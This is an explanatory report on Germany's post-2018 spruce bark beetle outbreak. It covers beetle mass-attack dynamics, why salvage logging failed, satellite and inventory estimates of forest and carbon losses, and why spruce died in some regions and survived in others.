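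A moderately dry spruce can have normal resin and still be in more danger, because it attracts more attacks and is worse at containing the fungus. In a real forest, a few trees with weak resin may matter more than the condition of the average tree, because beetles can get established in them. Both experiments tested only the start of an attack, with no more than 20 beetles on a tree at a time, so they can't show how a spruce that repels a few beetles would fare against a swarm.

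### Mass attack

A swarm forms because beetles that have found a suitable tree attract others. A male lands and bores into the bark. If the resin does not stop him, he releases an *aggregation pheromone*, a scent that attracts both males and females. He makes one of its two main components, cis-verbenol, from α-pinene, a terpene in the tree's resin. More α-pinene escapes as the beetles tear open the resin canals, and this may add to the attraction.

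It is less clear how the first males choose a tree. Scientists have not shown in the field that the smell of spruce alone attracts them. The males may land more or less at random and test the bark, in which case they would find weak trees mostly by trying many.

The fungi also help at this stage by breaking down the tree's toxins, and some of them produce a component of the pheromone. When the bark is full, yeasts and probably fungi turn cis-verbenol into verbenone, which keeps further beetles away and prevents overcrowding. Beetles that arrive late have to look for another tree, often one close by.

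Each beetle that bores into a spruce uses up part of the tree's defence. A vigorous spruce can defeat a few beetles but not a mass attack (Burchards, Kandasamy and Andersson, 2026, *Host tree preference and performance of the Eurasian spruce bark beetle*). There must therefore be some number of beetles, m, that is just enough to overwhelm a given tree. A strong tree has a high m, and a tree weakened by drought has a lower one. For a fallen trunk, m is close to the small number needed to start a brood.

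This explains why the beetles can switch from dying trees to healthy ones without changing their behaviour. A healthy tree survives if fewer than m beetles reach it, and most of those beetles fail. Once a storm or drought has allowed enough beetles to build up nearby, they can reach m on healthy trees too. Their food supply then grows from a few dying trees to almost every mature spruce within flying distance.

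Much of the German forest was old enough to be at risk. The beetles usually attack trees older than 60 years and thicker than 20 cm, though in an outbreak they also attack smaller ones. Conifers that were 41 to 60 years old in the 2012 inventory, a group enlarged by postwar planting, were 47 to 66 in 2018, so the oldest were just reaching the age the beetles prefer.

Let B be the number of beetles from one infested tree that survive to attack others, and m the number needed to kill a tree. The beetles can then kill about R = B/m further trees. The infestation grows if R is above one and dies out if it is below one. Drought can raise R by lowering m. If m falls by half, the same brood can kill twice as many trees. Das and colleagues use a similar idea in their model, which counts beetles in groups just large enough to colonise one tree. Each infested tree produces between 4 and 24 such groups,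 depending on the beetles' reproduction rate.

The beetles can attack other trees when spruce runs short, but these are poorer hosts. Kandasamy and Andersson have seen attacks on Scots pine in hot, dry summers when the spruces nearby were already infested. To test how well the beetles do in pine, Burchards and colleagues put ten males and ten females on each of five spruce logs and five pine logs. The beetles bred in both, but those on pine had fewer and lighter offspring. In a separate test, males in pine gave off less cis-verbenol, so a mass attack on pine is probably less likely. The tests used cut logs in a laboratory, which lack the defences of a living tree, but the results help to explain why the outbreak mainly killed spruce.

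### Warm summers and extra generations

Drought made each infested tree more dangerous to the others, and warmth increased the number of times a year that beetles could spread from infested trees, because insects develop faster when it is warm. In the 2013 experiment, the beetles did not leave their bottles below about 16 °C, and more of them became active as the temperature rose.

Foresters can estimate the number of beetle generations from a *heat sum*. They add up the degrees by which each day's temperature exceeds the threshold for development over the season. A generation is complete when the sum reaches a fixed number of degree-days. PHENIPS, a model that Baier, Pennerstorfer and Schopf published in 2007, works in a similar way, and iLand uses it to calculate how many broods the beetles can finish in a year.

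To illustrate with round numbers, if a generation needs 600 degree-days and the beetles have 150 days averaging 10 degrees above the threshold, they collect 1,500 degree-days, enough for two generations and half of a third. If the same season is 2 degrees warmer, they collect 1,800 and can complete three. A fairly small rise in temperature can thus add a whole generation, though an equal rise from a different starting temperature may add none.

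According to Giupponi and colleagues, the beetles typically produce one generation a year in high or northern forests and can produce up to three in milder places. To see how much difference a third generation makes, suppose that each infested tree produces enough beetles to infest R others in every generation. The table shows how many trees the descendants of one tree's beetles could infest at the start of the following spring.

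| Assumed R | Summers | Two generations a year | Three generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 64 | 512 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 4,096 | 262,144 |

Even an R of 4, the lowest value Das and colleagues use, gives impossible results over three summers. Beetles die in winter, and many don't find a tree. Netherer and colleagues cite losses of up to 50% on the first day of flight in their review. Halving the lowest value to an R of 2 allows for such losses. R also wouldn't stay the same for three years in a real outbreak, because trees run out and the weather changes.

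The ratio between the last two columns grows each year. With R at 2, a third generation each summer leaves twice as many beetles after one summer and eight times as many after three. A forester who judged how quickly beetles spread from outbreaks in cooler decades would therefore have underestimated their numbers by a larger factor each year.

The table leaves out *sister broods*, the further broods a female can produce without mating again. After laying some of her eggs, she can leave the tree, feed to restore her reserves and lay more eggs in another. The parents can therefore infest new trees before their first offspring have left the old one.

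### Why felling failed to contain the outbreak

Salvage logging can stop an outbreak if foresters find the infested trees, fell them, and either take them out of the forest or strip their bark before the brood flies. Removing a tree later does nothing to slow the outbreak, because the beetles have already left.

The deadline is hard to meet because an infested spruce may at first show no symptoms except small holes in the bark, sometimes several metres up the trunk. By the time the crown changes colour, some of the beetles may have left. Warm weather shortens the time further because the brood develops faster. Sister broods also shorten it, because the parent beetles leave before their offspring.

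Foresters also have to find most of the infested trees. Removing a share c of them in time cuts the average number of new infestations per infested tree from R to R(1 − c). The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below one, so c must be greater than 1 − 1/R. In every generation, foresters have to remove more than half of the infested trees if R is 2, more than three quarters if R is 4, and about 96% if R is 24, the top of the range in the model. A hot, dry year raises R, so foresters have to find a larger share of the infested trees, and they have less time to do it.

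In practice crews can handle only so many trees, so the share they remove falls as the outbreak grows. Suppose that the crews in a district can clear 1,000 infested trees per generation and that R is 2. From 1,900 infested trees, the next generations bring 1,800, then 1,600, 1,200 and 400, after which the crews can clear everything. From 2,100, the numbers rise to 2,200, 2,400, 2,800 and 3,600. The crews work equally hard in both cases, and a difference of about 10% at the start decides whether they succeed. (The calculation leaves out beetles that fly in from neighbouring districts, which would make containment harder.)

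This may be why a method that had worked in many smaller outbreaks failed after 2018. The storms had raised the starting number, the drought raised R, and so many regions needed help at once that they could not easily borrow each other's crews and machines. Felled trees then had to wait for transport and storage space. If they waited in the forest with their bark on, the beetles could still finish developing and fly.

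The timber market made this worse. After a local storm, an owner can usually sell damaged wood because most forests elsewhere are unharmed. After 2018, owners across Central Europe had to sell spruce at the same time, but sawmills could take only limited amounts, so the price of spruce timber collapsed. Das and colleagues list sharper swings in timber prices among the effects of outbreaks that begin with drought.

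Owners normally pay for salvage logging by selling the wood. Once the price falls below the cost of felling and transport, an owner loses money on every infested tree he removes, even though removing it would still protect his neighbours. Leaving the tree standing avoids that loss but passes much of the damage on to others. With so many small private owners, it was unlikely that all of them would act in time.

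In the earlier example, a lower price could lead some owners to stop felling, reducing the number of trees cleared per generation from 1,000 to 800. The 1,900 infested trees would then lead to 2,200 in the next generation instead of 1,800, so an outbreak that the district could have contained at the old price would grow.

Spruce had been a dependable source of income, but it was now losing much of its value just when owners needed money to protect their remaining spruce. In the accounts of a single forest, the risk of growing spruce had looked like the chance of losing some trees and selling them at a discount. Those accounts could not show what the wood would be worth if other owners' trees died too.

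### An outbreak that fed itself

Unlike the drought, the beetles came from within the forest. They bred in the trees they killed, and their offspring attacked more trees, so the death of one stand raised the danger to those around it.

When beetles are scarce, a healthy spruce kills the few that attack it. As their numbers grow, they can overwhelm stronger and stronger trees. Beetles then breed in these trees, which may have thicker and more nourishing bark, so trees that had limited the outbreak began to add to it.

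Felling also created forest edges, which Das and colleagues list among the conditions that make a beetle attack more likely. Every clearing, whether made by beetles or crews, left trees that had grown up in their neighbours' shade standing in the sun. In the iLand model, storm damage also starts at such edges. Removing infested trees was still worthwhile if it happened in time, but crews who came too late created an edge without removing the beetles.

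As more trees died, delays in getting crews grew longer and wood prices fell. Owners therefore removed a smaller share of the infested trees, and more beetles escaped. Any one of these effects might have been manageable, but after 2018 they occurred together and each increased the others.

This also helps to explain why trees kept dying after rain returned. The beetles already in the forest could go on attacking, and the trees still bore the effects of the dry years. During the second Austrian experiment, plenty of rain fell between April and September 2020, and both groups of trees were better supplied with water that summer. Yet the boxes on both groups recorded more attacks than in 2019. Netherer and colleagues also found that the length of the patches *Grosmannia* caused in 2020 depended about as much on how dry a tree had been in 2019 as on how dry it was in 2020.

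By 2021, German foresters could not expect one wetter season to end the outbreak. It would end only when R fell below one and stayed there. That could happen because the trees recovered, cooler weather slowed the beetles, natural enemies killed enough of them, or too few mature spruces were left within reach.

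## What was lost, and how the forests stood by 2026

Germany has no single figure for its forest losses. Satellite researchers measure where tree crowns have disappeared, inventory teams measure the trees that remain, and forestry statisticians count the harvested timber. Their figures for the same years can differ by hundreds of thousands of hectares without any of them being wrong.

### How researchers detect losses from space

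The most detailed maps come from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). *Forest canopy cover loss dynamics in Germany between 2017 and 2024*, by Thonfeld, Kacic and colleagues, measures *canopy cover loss* month by month from September 2017 to September 2024. Canopy cover loss is the area whose tree crowns have disappeared for any reason. The study uses about 51,000 images from the European Sentinel-2 and American Landsat satellites, and each pixel of its map covers 10 by 10 metres.

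For every pixel they calculated a *disturbance index* from its brightness (B), greenness (G) and wetness (W). A clearing or a group of dead spruces is brighter, less green and drier than healthy forest. They expressed each of the three values as a distance from the average for forest of the same type, conifer or broadleaved, in standard deviations. The index is

DI = B − (G + W).

If a clearing is one standard deviation brighter than the average conifer forest and one standard deviation lower in both greenness and wetness, its index is 1 − (−1 − 1) = 3. Healthy forest usually has a slightly negative index.

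Clouds are bright too, so for each month the researchers used a value near the bottom of the range (the tenth percentile), which a stray cloud hardly affects. They subtracted the pixel's 2017 median from this value and recorded a loss if the difference stayed above 2 for at least six months in a row. They left out pixels that crossed the threshold only in winter, when broadleaved trees are bare.

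The six-month rule excludes trees that merely drop their leaves early in a dry summer, but it can't distinguish between causes of loss. The map therefore overstates the dieback by counting planned harvests and forest cleared for an opencast mine along with damage from storms, fire and beetles. It also understates the dieback by missing most single dead trees scattered among living ones, which are too small to change a pixel enough to be recorded.

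Thonfeld and colleagues checked their map against 8,674 points that other researchers had assessed independently for 2018 to 2022. The map was correct at 92% of the points where it showed a loss. It showed a loss at only 80% of the points where a disturbance had happened, so it missed real losses more often than it recorded false ones.

### Half a million hectares by spring 2021

The DLR group published its first national figure while the beetles were still spreading. *A First Assessment of Canopy Cover Loss in Germany's Forests* (Thonfeld, Gessner and colleagues, 2022) reported a loss of 501,361 hectares, or 4.9% of the forest, between January 2018 and April 2021. But a conference abstract, *Recent forest cover loss in Germany after the 2018-2020 drought years* (Thonfeld, Gessner and colleagues, 2022), gives 588,489 hectares for the same period.

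The difference most likely comes from how losses detected in the last winter were handled. In the full paper, the researchers deleted every loss they had detected in broadleaved forest between November 2020 and April 2021, because bare trees can look like dead ones and there were no images yet from the following summer to check them against. The abstract doesn't mention this step, so its extra 87,000 hectares may be mostly false alarms, although neither text explains the gap. The paper's figure is the better one to use, because it went through peer review and the correction is documented. The abstract's figure looks like an update because it dates from a conference in May 2022, four months after the paper appeared.

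The lower figure, a mapped total of 501,361 hectares, is uncertain and probably too low as a count of lost canopy. The researchers considered the 380,000 hectares up to October 2020 reliable but were less sure of the roughly 122,000 hectares from the final winter. They also estimated the total from sample points they had checked by eye, and got 643,735 hectares, give or take 120,726. The bottom of that range, about 523,000 hectares, is still above the mapped total.

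Official statistics for about the same period gave a much smaller area, about 295,000 hectares. They covered only land that owners would have to replant because too few young trees were left to form a new forest. A hectare where beetles killed the old spruces above a layer of young beeches counts as canopy loss but doesn't need replanting. The satellite figure also includes some storm-damaged land where healthy trees were still standing.

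### The total to 2024 and the annual rate

Thonfeld and colleagues put the loss from September 2017 to September 2024 at 924,071 hectares, or 8.4% of Germany's forest. Conifer forest accounted for 84.5% of the loss. Annual losses peaked in 2020 and then fell.

| Period | Canopy cover loss (hectares) |
|---|---|
| September–December 2017 | 16,595 |
| 2018 | 106,461 |
| 2020 | 176,912 |
| 2023 | 87,415 |
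| January–June 2024 | 67,591 |
| July–September 2024 (low confidence) | 87,253 |

Subtracting these from the total leaves about 382,000 hectares for 2019, 2021 and 2022 together, or about 127,000 a year.

The researchers left the last row out of their annual statistics because they could not confirm those losses. Their test requires a loss to last six months, and the series ended too soon for any loss that began in those three months to meet it. Counting the row would mean that Germany lost as much canopy in three months as in the whole of 2023. Without it, the total is about 837,000 hectares.

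DLR's 2025 press release *Satellite data for Germany's forests in distress* says the losses have "almost doubled since 2021". This refers to the cumulative total, which rose from about 501,000 hectares to more than 900,000. A reader could easily take it to mean that the forest was disappearing twice as fast, but the loss in 2023 was about half that of 2020. The total also includes planned harvests, so it would keep rising even if beetle damage stopped.

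Losses averaged about 12,500 hectares a month from January 2018 to April 2021 and about 8,400 from May 2021 to June 2024. The comparison is rough because the second figure comes from subtracting one map from another, and the mapping method changed between them. The older method, for example, required only two months above the threshold but excluded areas that had turned green again by the end of the period.

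The series has no ordinary years because its baseline is 2017 and the storm losses began that autumn. This makes it hard to say how far the 2023 figure of 87,415 hectares was above normal.

### Losses by species

Wegler and colleagues combined this loss map with a map of the species that dominated each pixel in 2016. Between 2018 and 2024, spruce-dominated forest lost 4,497 square kilometres of canopy. That was just over half of the national loss, although spruce dominated only 22% of the forest. Pine came second with 1,893 square kilometres, or 7.4% of its area, while beech lost 284 and oak 175.

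Spruce lost almost 1,200 square kilometres in 2020 alone, about 4% of its area, and made up more than 60% of all canopy loss in 2020 and 2021. Pine lost between 0.8% and 1.4% of its area each year, without a clear peak.

Rotation lengths give a rough estimate of how much would have been felled anyway. Wegler and colleagues cite 80 to 120 years for pine, so felling at an even pace would clear about 6 to 9% of the area in seven years. They conclude that pine's 7.4% loss slightly exceeds normal harvest, but it falls within that range, so ordinary felling could explain most of it.

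If spruce has a similar rotation, its loss of 18.6% is 10 to 13 percentage points more than planned harvest would explain. Damage probably accounts for more than that, since BMEL reports that from the winter of 2017/18 foresters felled almost only damaged trees and postponed other work. The estimate is crude because much planned felling in Germany removes single trees and leaves no gap a satellite could detect.

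The same problem affects the low figures for beech and oak. Wegler and colleagues cite a test in beech forest in which satellite data showed gaps 30 metres wide but not the removal of scattered trees. A drought-stricken beech may also lose only part of its crown. They also cite a field study from central Germany in which about 7% of beeches and around half of the spruces died in the 2018–2019 drought. Beech therefore suffered more than a canopy loss of 1% suggests, but still far less than spruce.

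The maps' monthly figures are a better guide to when the canopy was lost than to when the trees died. Two thirds of all canopy loss appears between November and April, when the beetles are inactive. Winter storms and planned felling on frozen ground explain part of this, but crews also cleared many spruces in winter that beetles had killed the summer before, and cloudy months can delay detection until spring. Spruce losses also peak in August, when beetle numbers are high.

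### What the inventory teams found in 2022

*Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory* (Riedel, 2024) reports that around 100 teams measured more than 520,000 trees at almost 80,000 points. They worked from April 2021 to December 2022, while the outbreak was still going on. About 2% of the country's spruce volume had died within the year before the teams arrived, and in the worst-hit state the figure was 11%.

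Spruce had fallen from 25.4% of the timber-growing area in 2012 to 20.9%, a loss of 461,000 hectares, or 16.8% of its own area. Pine, at 21.8%, had replaced it as Germany's most common tree.

The table sets the inventory's changes in area beside the canopy losses measured by satellite, with the latter converted to hectares.

| Species | Canopy loss, 2018–2024 (ha) | Canopy loss as share of species' area | Change in species' area, 2012–2022 (ha) |
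|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce | 449,700 | 18.6% | −461,000 |
| Pine | 189,300 | 7.4% | −41,000 |
| Beech | 28,400 | about 1% | +130,000 |
| Oak | 17,500 | about 1% | +119,000 |

The satellite study counted every hectare that lost its canopy, whatever grew there afterwards. The inventory recorded what was growing in 2022, including young trees. When an owner fells a pine stand and pines grow back, the canopy loss goes up but the pine area stays the same, which helps explain why the two figures for pine are so far apart.

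The two figures for spruce are almost equal partly by coincidence. The inventory period includes six years before the drought and leaves out the losses of 2023 and 2024. The species map also starts from a smaller spruce area than the 2012 inventory, because it includes only places where spruce dominated the canopy. Both sources show that Germany lost a large part of its spruce, but their close match is not evidence that either figure is accurate to within a few thousand hectares.

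Beech and oak gained ground partly because owners had spent years converting conifer stands and other trees often came up where spruce had died. But BMEL warns that beech now shows clear damage that was not yet visible during the survey.

BMEL reports the largest area of any of these sources. The teams found signs of storm, drought, insect or similar damage since 2012 on 2 million hectares, or 19% of the timber-growing land. Much of this land lost only some of its trees, but the teams also found 95,000 hectares with no trees at all and another 278,000 hectares of gaps. BMEL had feared more bare land, but many stands already had younger trees growing under the old ones.

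### Timber, growth and income

German forestry felled 60.1 million cubic metres of damaged timber in 2020, the most in any year since the data series began in 1990. Storm Friederike, by comparison, had brought down about 11 million. Damaged timber was almost 75% of all the wood felled in 2020, so owners felled about 20 million cubic metres by choice.

According to the inventory, an average of 56 million cubic metres of spruce a year was felled or died between 2012 and 2022. BMEL attributes 62% of this to damage of all kinds and 46% to drought and insects alone. Drought and insects therefore accounted for about 26 million cubic metres a year on average, but since the drought began only in 2018, the yearly amount after that must have been far higher. These volumes include wood that stayed in the forest, so they don't match harvest statistics exactly. Of all the damaged wood, 14% was never used.

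Growth did not make up for the losses. Compared with 2012, the volume of living spruce fell by 190 million cubic metres, or 16%. For all species together, BMEL and Riedel both report a decline of 220 million cubic metres since 2017. That is about 6%, since Germany's forests hold 3.7 billion cubic metres of wood, and it fits the drop from 358 to 335 cubic metres per hectare. Both sources give the decline as "18.2 percent", which must be a mistake, though it would roughly fit spruce alone.

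The forest also grows more slowly. BMEL reports annual growth of 101.5 million cubic metres, 16% less than in the previous inventory. Riedel, who works at the institute that coordinated the survey, puts the decline at around 20%. BMEL also gives the average age of spruce as 73 years, while Riedel gives 62, and neither explains the difference.

Both attribute the lower growth to the loss of spruce, the ageing of the forest and the drought. The growth figure is an average over ten years, more than half of which came before the drought. If growth was normal before the drought, it must have fallen by much more than 16% afterwards.

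Part of this decline will last. Spruce adds 13.0 cubic metres of wood per hectare each year and beech 8.7, so a hectare that changes from spruce to beech produces about a third less wood. Many of the dead spruces were also middle-aged, when spruce grows fastest, so their owners lost decades of rapid future growth as well as the standing timber.

The owners' financial losses are harder to establish. Log prices were low during the pandemic, while busy builders kept demand for sawn timber high. Firewood and pellets cost 86% more in August 2022 than a year earlier, but only owners whose trees were still healthy could wait for better prices.

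A full account of the losses would add up the timber sold too cheaply, the timber never sold, the lost growth, and the cost of clearing and replanting. It would also deduct what owners earned from trees they would have felled soon anyway. Totals in euros can therefore differ widely depending on which of these items they include.

### From carbon sink to carbon source

German forests had been a carbon sink for decades, taking up more carbon than they released, but they became a carbon source between 2017 and 2022. Living trees lost 41.5 million tonnes of carbon while deadwood gained only 11.3 million, and Riedel reports that the soil did not make up the difference.

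Excluding soil, the net loss is about 30 million tonnes of carbon, or about 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (22 million a year). The actual loss would be smaller if the soil took up some of the carbon.

The living trees still held about 1% more carbon in 2022 than in 2012. The forest gained a lot of carbon in the first half of the decade, then lost most of that gain. Tree deaths and slower growth both contributed to the loss, so an end to the beetle outbreak would not by itself restore the carbon sink to its former size.

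Some of the carbon that left the forest is still stored in wood products. A spruce that becomes a roof beam counts as a loss to the forest, but its carbon stays in the building. BMEL estimates that Germany's stock of products made from domestic wood takes up about 4 million tonnes more carbon dioxide a year than it releases. This offsets a small part of the forest's loss. Deadwood, by contrast, will keep releasing carbon for years as it rots.

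### The forests in 2025 and 2026

After 2020 the outbreak faded in some regions and moved into others. Thonfeld and colleagues found that by 2023 and 2024 the heaviest losses were in the hills along the border between Thuringia and Bavaria. Losses were also increasing in the Ore Mountains, which had kept much of their spruce until then.

The surviving trees were slow to recover. Every year since 1984, surveyors have assessed how many leaves or needles are missing from the crowns of a fixed sample of trees. In 2020, only 21% of the trees had no visible damage. Wegler and colleagues report the same figure for 2024, even though 2023 and 2024 were wetter than usual. Trees can live for a long time with thin crowns, so the figure indicates poor health but does not predict how many will die. It is still a reason to doubt that the forest would withstand another long drought better than the last one.

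Beetle infestation declined in 2025. In Thuringia, the volume of beetle-infested timber fell from almost 3.5 million cubic metres in 2024 to about 473,000, a drop of more than 85%. The volume in Bavaria also fell sharply.

The timber figures don't show whether the outbreak subsided because of the weather or because the beetles ran short of mature spruces. If the weather was the main reason, the outbreak could return with the next hot, dry summer. If the beetles ran short of trees, the worst-hit districts are safer for now, but only because they have little spruce left.

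Neither explanation gives much reason to think the remaining spruce is safe. Spruce still covered about 2.3 million hectares in 2022, much of it in the south, where losses had been lower. In August 2026, heat again put spruce at risk in parts of the Black Forest. Infested spruces can stay green for weeks, so foresters may not know until 2027 how many trees the beetles infested that summer.

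## Why some spruce forests died and others survived

Between 2018 and 2024, Saxony-Anhalt lost 76.7% of its spruce canopy and Bavaria lost 7.0%, according to Wegler and colleagues. Thonfeld and colleagues, who used the same record of canopy loss but a different map of tree species, got 67.3% and 7.4%. (Wegler and colleagues also mention around 5% for Bavaria, but that matches its loss across all species.) Both groups found that Saxony-Anhalt lost about 28,000 hectares of spruce. Their percentages differ because they started from different estimates of the state's original spruce area, which work out at about 36,000 hectares for Wegler and colleagues and 42,000 for Thonfeld and colleagues.

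The table gives Wegler and colleagues' results for eight states, all in percent.

| State | Spruce share of forest, 2016 | Spruce canopy lost | Pine canopy lost | Beech canopy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxony-Anhalt | 7.6 | 76.7 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 20.3 | 58.7 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| Hesse | 11.5 | 42.1 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Thuringia | 33.7 | 34.5 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Saxony | 32.2 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 1.2 |
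| Schleswig-Holstein | 8.0 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Bavaria | 42.2 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Baden-Württemberg | 28.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |

These losses include planned felling, which alone would clear roughly 6 to 9% of the spruce in seven years. The losses in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg are therefore no larger than an ordinary harvest, although many of the trees felled there were probably already damaged.

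Why some stands died and others survived is hard to determine because the possible causes tend to occur together. A stand planted on a warm lowland site often contains only spruce of the same age, so its death fits several explanations. The most useful cases are stands where one possible cause was present without the others.

### The share of spruce in the forest

Thonfeld and colleagues looked for patterns at a finer scale than the states, using Germany's 608 forest growth districts, each with a fairly uniform climate, terrain and forest history. They tried to predict the share of canopy lost in each district from more than 40 characteristics, such as temperature, rainfall, altitude and the mix of species.

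The researchers used a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees, each built from a random sample of the districts. To find out how much a characteristic mattered, they shuffled its values among the districts and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the share of spruce worsened the predictions most. January temperatures, the balance between rainfall and evaporation, and the lowest altitude in the district also ranked high.

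The model explained about 39% of the variation between districts, with a typical error of about 6 percentage points. Thonfeld and colleagues call the link with spruce "statistical rather than causal". They note that the model has no data on the storms, droughts and heatwaves. It also leaves out stand age, soil, and whether spruce grew in pure or mixed stands.

The link is also partly arithmetic, because the researchers were predicting canopy loss in the whole forest. Suppose that spruce loses 20% of its canopy everywhere and all other trees lose 2%. A district with 10% spruce then loses 3.8% of its canopy, and a district with 60% spruce loses 12.8%. The share of spruce predicts the losses perfectly in this example, even though spruce is equally at risk in both districts.

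Judging by losses of spruce alone, the tree does not appear to have been in more danger in states where it was more common. Bavaria had the largest share of spruce and one of the lowest losses, while Saxony-Anhalt had little spruce and lost most of it. Across the 13 states that Wegler and colleagues list, the correlation between spruce's share of the forest and the share of spruce lost is about −0.4. With so few states, this could easily be chance, and a state is far too large a unit to show the effects of beetles flying a few hundred metres. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the regions with the most spruce were bound to suffer most.

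The model may also underestimate the role of climate. Several of its temperature and rainfall measures overlap, so when the researchers shuffled one of them, the others still provided much of the same information. The share of spruce overlaps less with other measures, so its role is less likely to be underestimated in this way.

### Native and planted spruce

Many foresters and scientists blame the dieback on planting spruce on unsuitable sites. *Extreme heat in 2018 drastically impacted forests in Europe* (2020), a news report, quotes Schuldt, a plant ecologist at the University of Würzburg, who says the main reason spruce suffered most is that people had planted this mountain tree outside its natural habitat. If he is right, planted spruce on warm, dry land should have died far more often than spruce in the mountains where it is native.

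Some evidence links spruce damage to low elevation. Wegler and colleagues cite a study by Hallas and colleagues (2024) of two outbreaks in Austria. The first, from 2015 to 2018, struck forests below 600 m in the north, where damage depended significantly on the balance between rainfall and evaporation. In the Czech lowland landscape that Das and colleagues studied, at 240 to 540 m, beetles hit 46% of the spruce area between 2000 and 2021, nearly all of it after 2017. Wegler and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of the spruce area in the whole country was disturbed between 2016 and 2022.

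Spruce also does badly in Hungary, where the climate is warmer still. Lisztes-Szabó, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-driven decline of Norway spruce in Central Europe*, asked residents how many spruces grew in their gardens and streets and how many had died or looked diseased in 2023. Of the 4,081 trees covered by 888 answers from 329 towns and villages, about 59% had died or showed signs of disease. The share was higher in counties with hotter summers (a correlation of nearly 0.5) and lower in counties with more rain (about −0.5).

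People with dead trees nearby were probably more likely to answer, so 59% may be too high. The comparison between counties is more convincing, because this bias could produce the same pattern only if it were stronger in the hot, dry counties.

However, planting spruce outside its natural range was clearly not enough on its own to kill a stand by 2024. According to Kahle and colleagues' figures, more than four fifths of the spruce in Baden-Württemberg grew where it would not naturally be common, yet the state lost only 6.5% of its spruce canopy. Schleswig-Holstein, in the northern lowlands far from the mountains where spruce is native, lost 9.2%. Its cool, damp coastal climate may have protected the trees, or the beetles may have had trouble spreading because the state has so little spruce.

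Native sites were not always safe either. The Harz is one of the enclaves where Kahle and colleagues consider spruce native, but the district of Harz lost 60.9% of its conifer canopy. That figure includes the district's lower slopes, so it doesn't show how many of the native stands near the top died. In 2006, long before the 2018 drought, beetles also attacked forests in the Šumava, the Czech side of the same mountains as the Bavarian Forest.

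The second Austrian outbreak, in 2021 and 2022, occurred in the southern mountains after storms and snow had broken many trees. It destroyed up to 2.4% of the growing stock, almost as much as the 2.6% at the peak of the lowland outbreak. High temperatures allowed the beetles to complete two generations a year at altitudes up to 1,400 m.

Spruce is native to much of Sweden too. *Long-term effects on nitrogen and benthic fauna of extreme weather events* describes a monitored forest at Aneboda, where 22% of the spruces were dead before a storm and 32% a year after it. The number of dead spruces then rose by about 5% a year, mainly because of beetles. By 2011, surveyors considered some plots too dangerous to enter because of the many fallen trunks.

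The natural range is therefore only a rough guide to the danger. Temperature and water supply seem to matter more directly, and both can change while the mapped range stays the same. A storm can also start an outbreak in a cool forest where drought alone might not have. Planting spruce on warm, dry sites seems to have raised the risk, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that spruce would have been safe if foresters had kept it within its natural range.

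### Spruce compared with beech and pine

Comparing species within a state holds the regional weather roughly constant. In Saxony-Anhalt, spruce lost 76.7% of its canopy, pine 10.5% and beech 1.6%. Beech lost less than 2% in every state, including those where most of the spruce disappeared. The differences in loss are so large that the choice of species must have mattered a great deal, even though the species often grow on different soils and at different altitudes.

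Satellite data exaggerate the contrast between spruce and beech, however, because they miss scattered dead trees. Nationally, spruce's canopy loss was about 18 times that of beech, but its death rate in the field study from central Germany was only about 7 times as high. The University of Würzburg's *Climate Extremes Will Cause Forest Changes* names both beech and spruce as the trees that suffered most in the 2018 drought.

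The drought was severe enough to kill beech, a native tree, on some of its natural sites, so unsuitable planting cannot be the whole explanation for the dieback. Most German beech grows where it would grow naturally, yet Schuldt saw several stands in northern Bavaria that had died completely, especially on shallow soil. The damage to beech remained patchy.

This patchiness did not always follow the water supply in a simple way. Wegler and colleagues describe a study of 520 mature beeches at 20 sites in southern Germany (Rieder et al., 2026), in which large trees on sites with plenty of water suffered more from the drought of 2018 and 2019. Perhaps trees that have always had enough water are less prepared for a shortage. If the same is true of spruce, good sites may not protect it as reliably as foresters expect.

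Both pine and spruce close the pores in their needles early in a drought, but *One Century of Forest Monitoring Data in Switzerland* describes Scots pine as more drought-tolerant, probably because it also has deep roots. Early pore closure alone is therefore unlikely to explain the spruce deaths. Spruce also has shallow roots and is attacked by a beetle that can kill whole stands.

Across the 13 states, pine losses also tended to be higher where spruce losses were high, with a correlation of about 0.6. Storms and drought may have been worse for all conifers in those states. But the maps could produce some of the same pattern, because satellite data sometimes misclassify one species as the other, and crews may remove pines along with infested spruces. Wegler and colleagues note that some losses in pine districts were associated with spruce losses next to them.

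Saxony-Anhalt lost a much larger share of its spruce than Bavaria did. Differences between tree species can't explain this, though they can explain why spruces died while the beeches around them survived.

### Pure and mixed stands

Mixing spruce with other trees could help it in two ways. Beetles may find fewer spruces within reach, and each spruce may get more water if its neighbours use less or take it from deeper soil. These effects call for different measures, although people often treat them as a single benefit of mixture. Planting pure spruce in small, separate blocks might limit the number of spruces beetles can reach without giving each tree more water. Thinning might improve the water supply but leave the remaining spruces within the beetles' reach. Honkaniemi and colleagues cite evidence that thinning leaves more water for these trees and helps them recover from drought.

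Suppose that N beetles leave a dead spruce, that a share h of them reach another mature spruce, and that killing this spruce takes m beetles. The beetles can then kill about

R = Nh/m

further trees. Mixture lowers h if other species stand between the spruces, and it raises m if the spruces are less short of water. Halving h and doubling m have the same effect on R. A researcher who only counts dead trees in pure and mixed stands therefore can't tell which of the two protected the spruces.

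The simulation by Honkaniemi and colleagues shows more about the first effect. They compared three ways of arranging the same amount of spruce in a landscape in eastern Austria. In the first arrangement, spruce grew in mixed stands throughout the landscape. In the second, it grew in pure clumps whose centres were 514 m apart, about as far as the simulated beetles could fly. In the third, it formed one large block in the highest part of the landscape. The table shows the average area that wind and beetles damaged each year when spruce made up 30% of the trees.

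| Arrangement of spruce | Wind damage (hectares a year) | Beetle damage (hectares a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed stands | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| Separate pure clumps | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| One pure block | 5.8 | 19.4 |

Beetles did the least damage in the separate clumps, although these were pure spruce. The figures somewhat exaggerate the clumps' advantage over mixed stands, because an infested hectare of mixed forest contains fewer spruces. But Honkaniemi and colleagues also conclude that the clumps suffered less from beetles. The damage depended on how easily beetles could reach the next spruce, so a pure stand could be fairly safe if other pure stands were far enough away.

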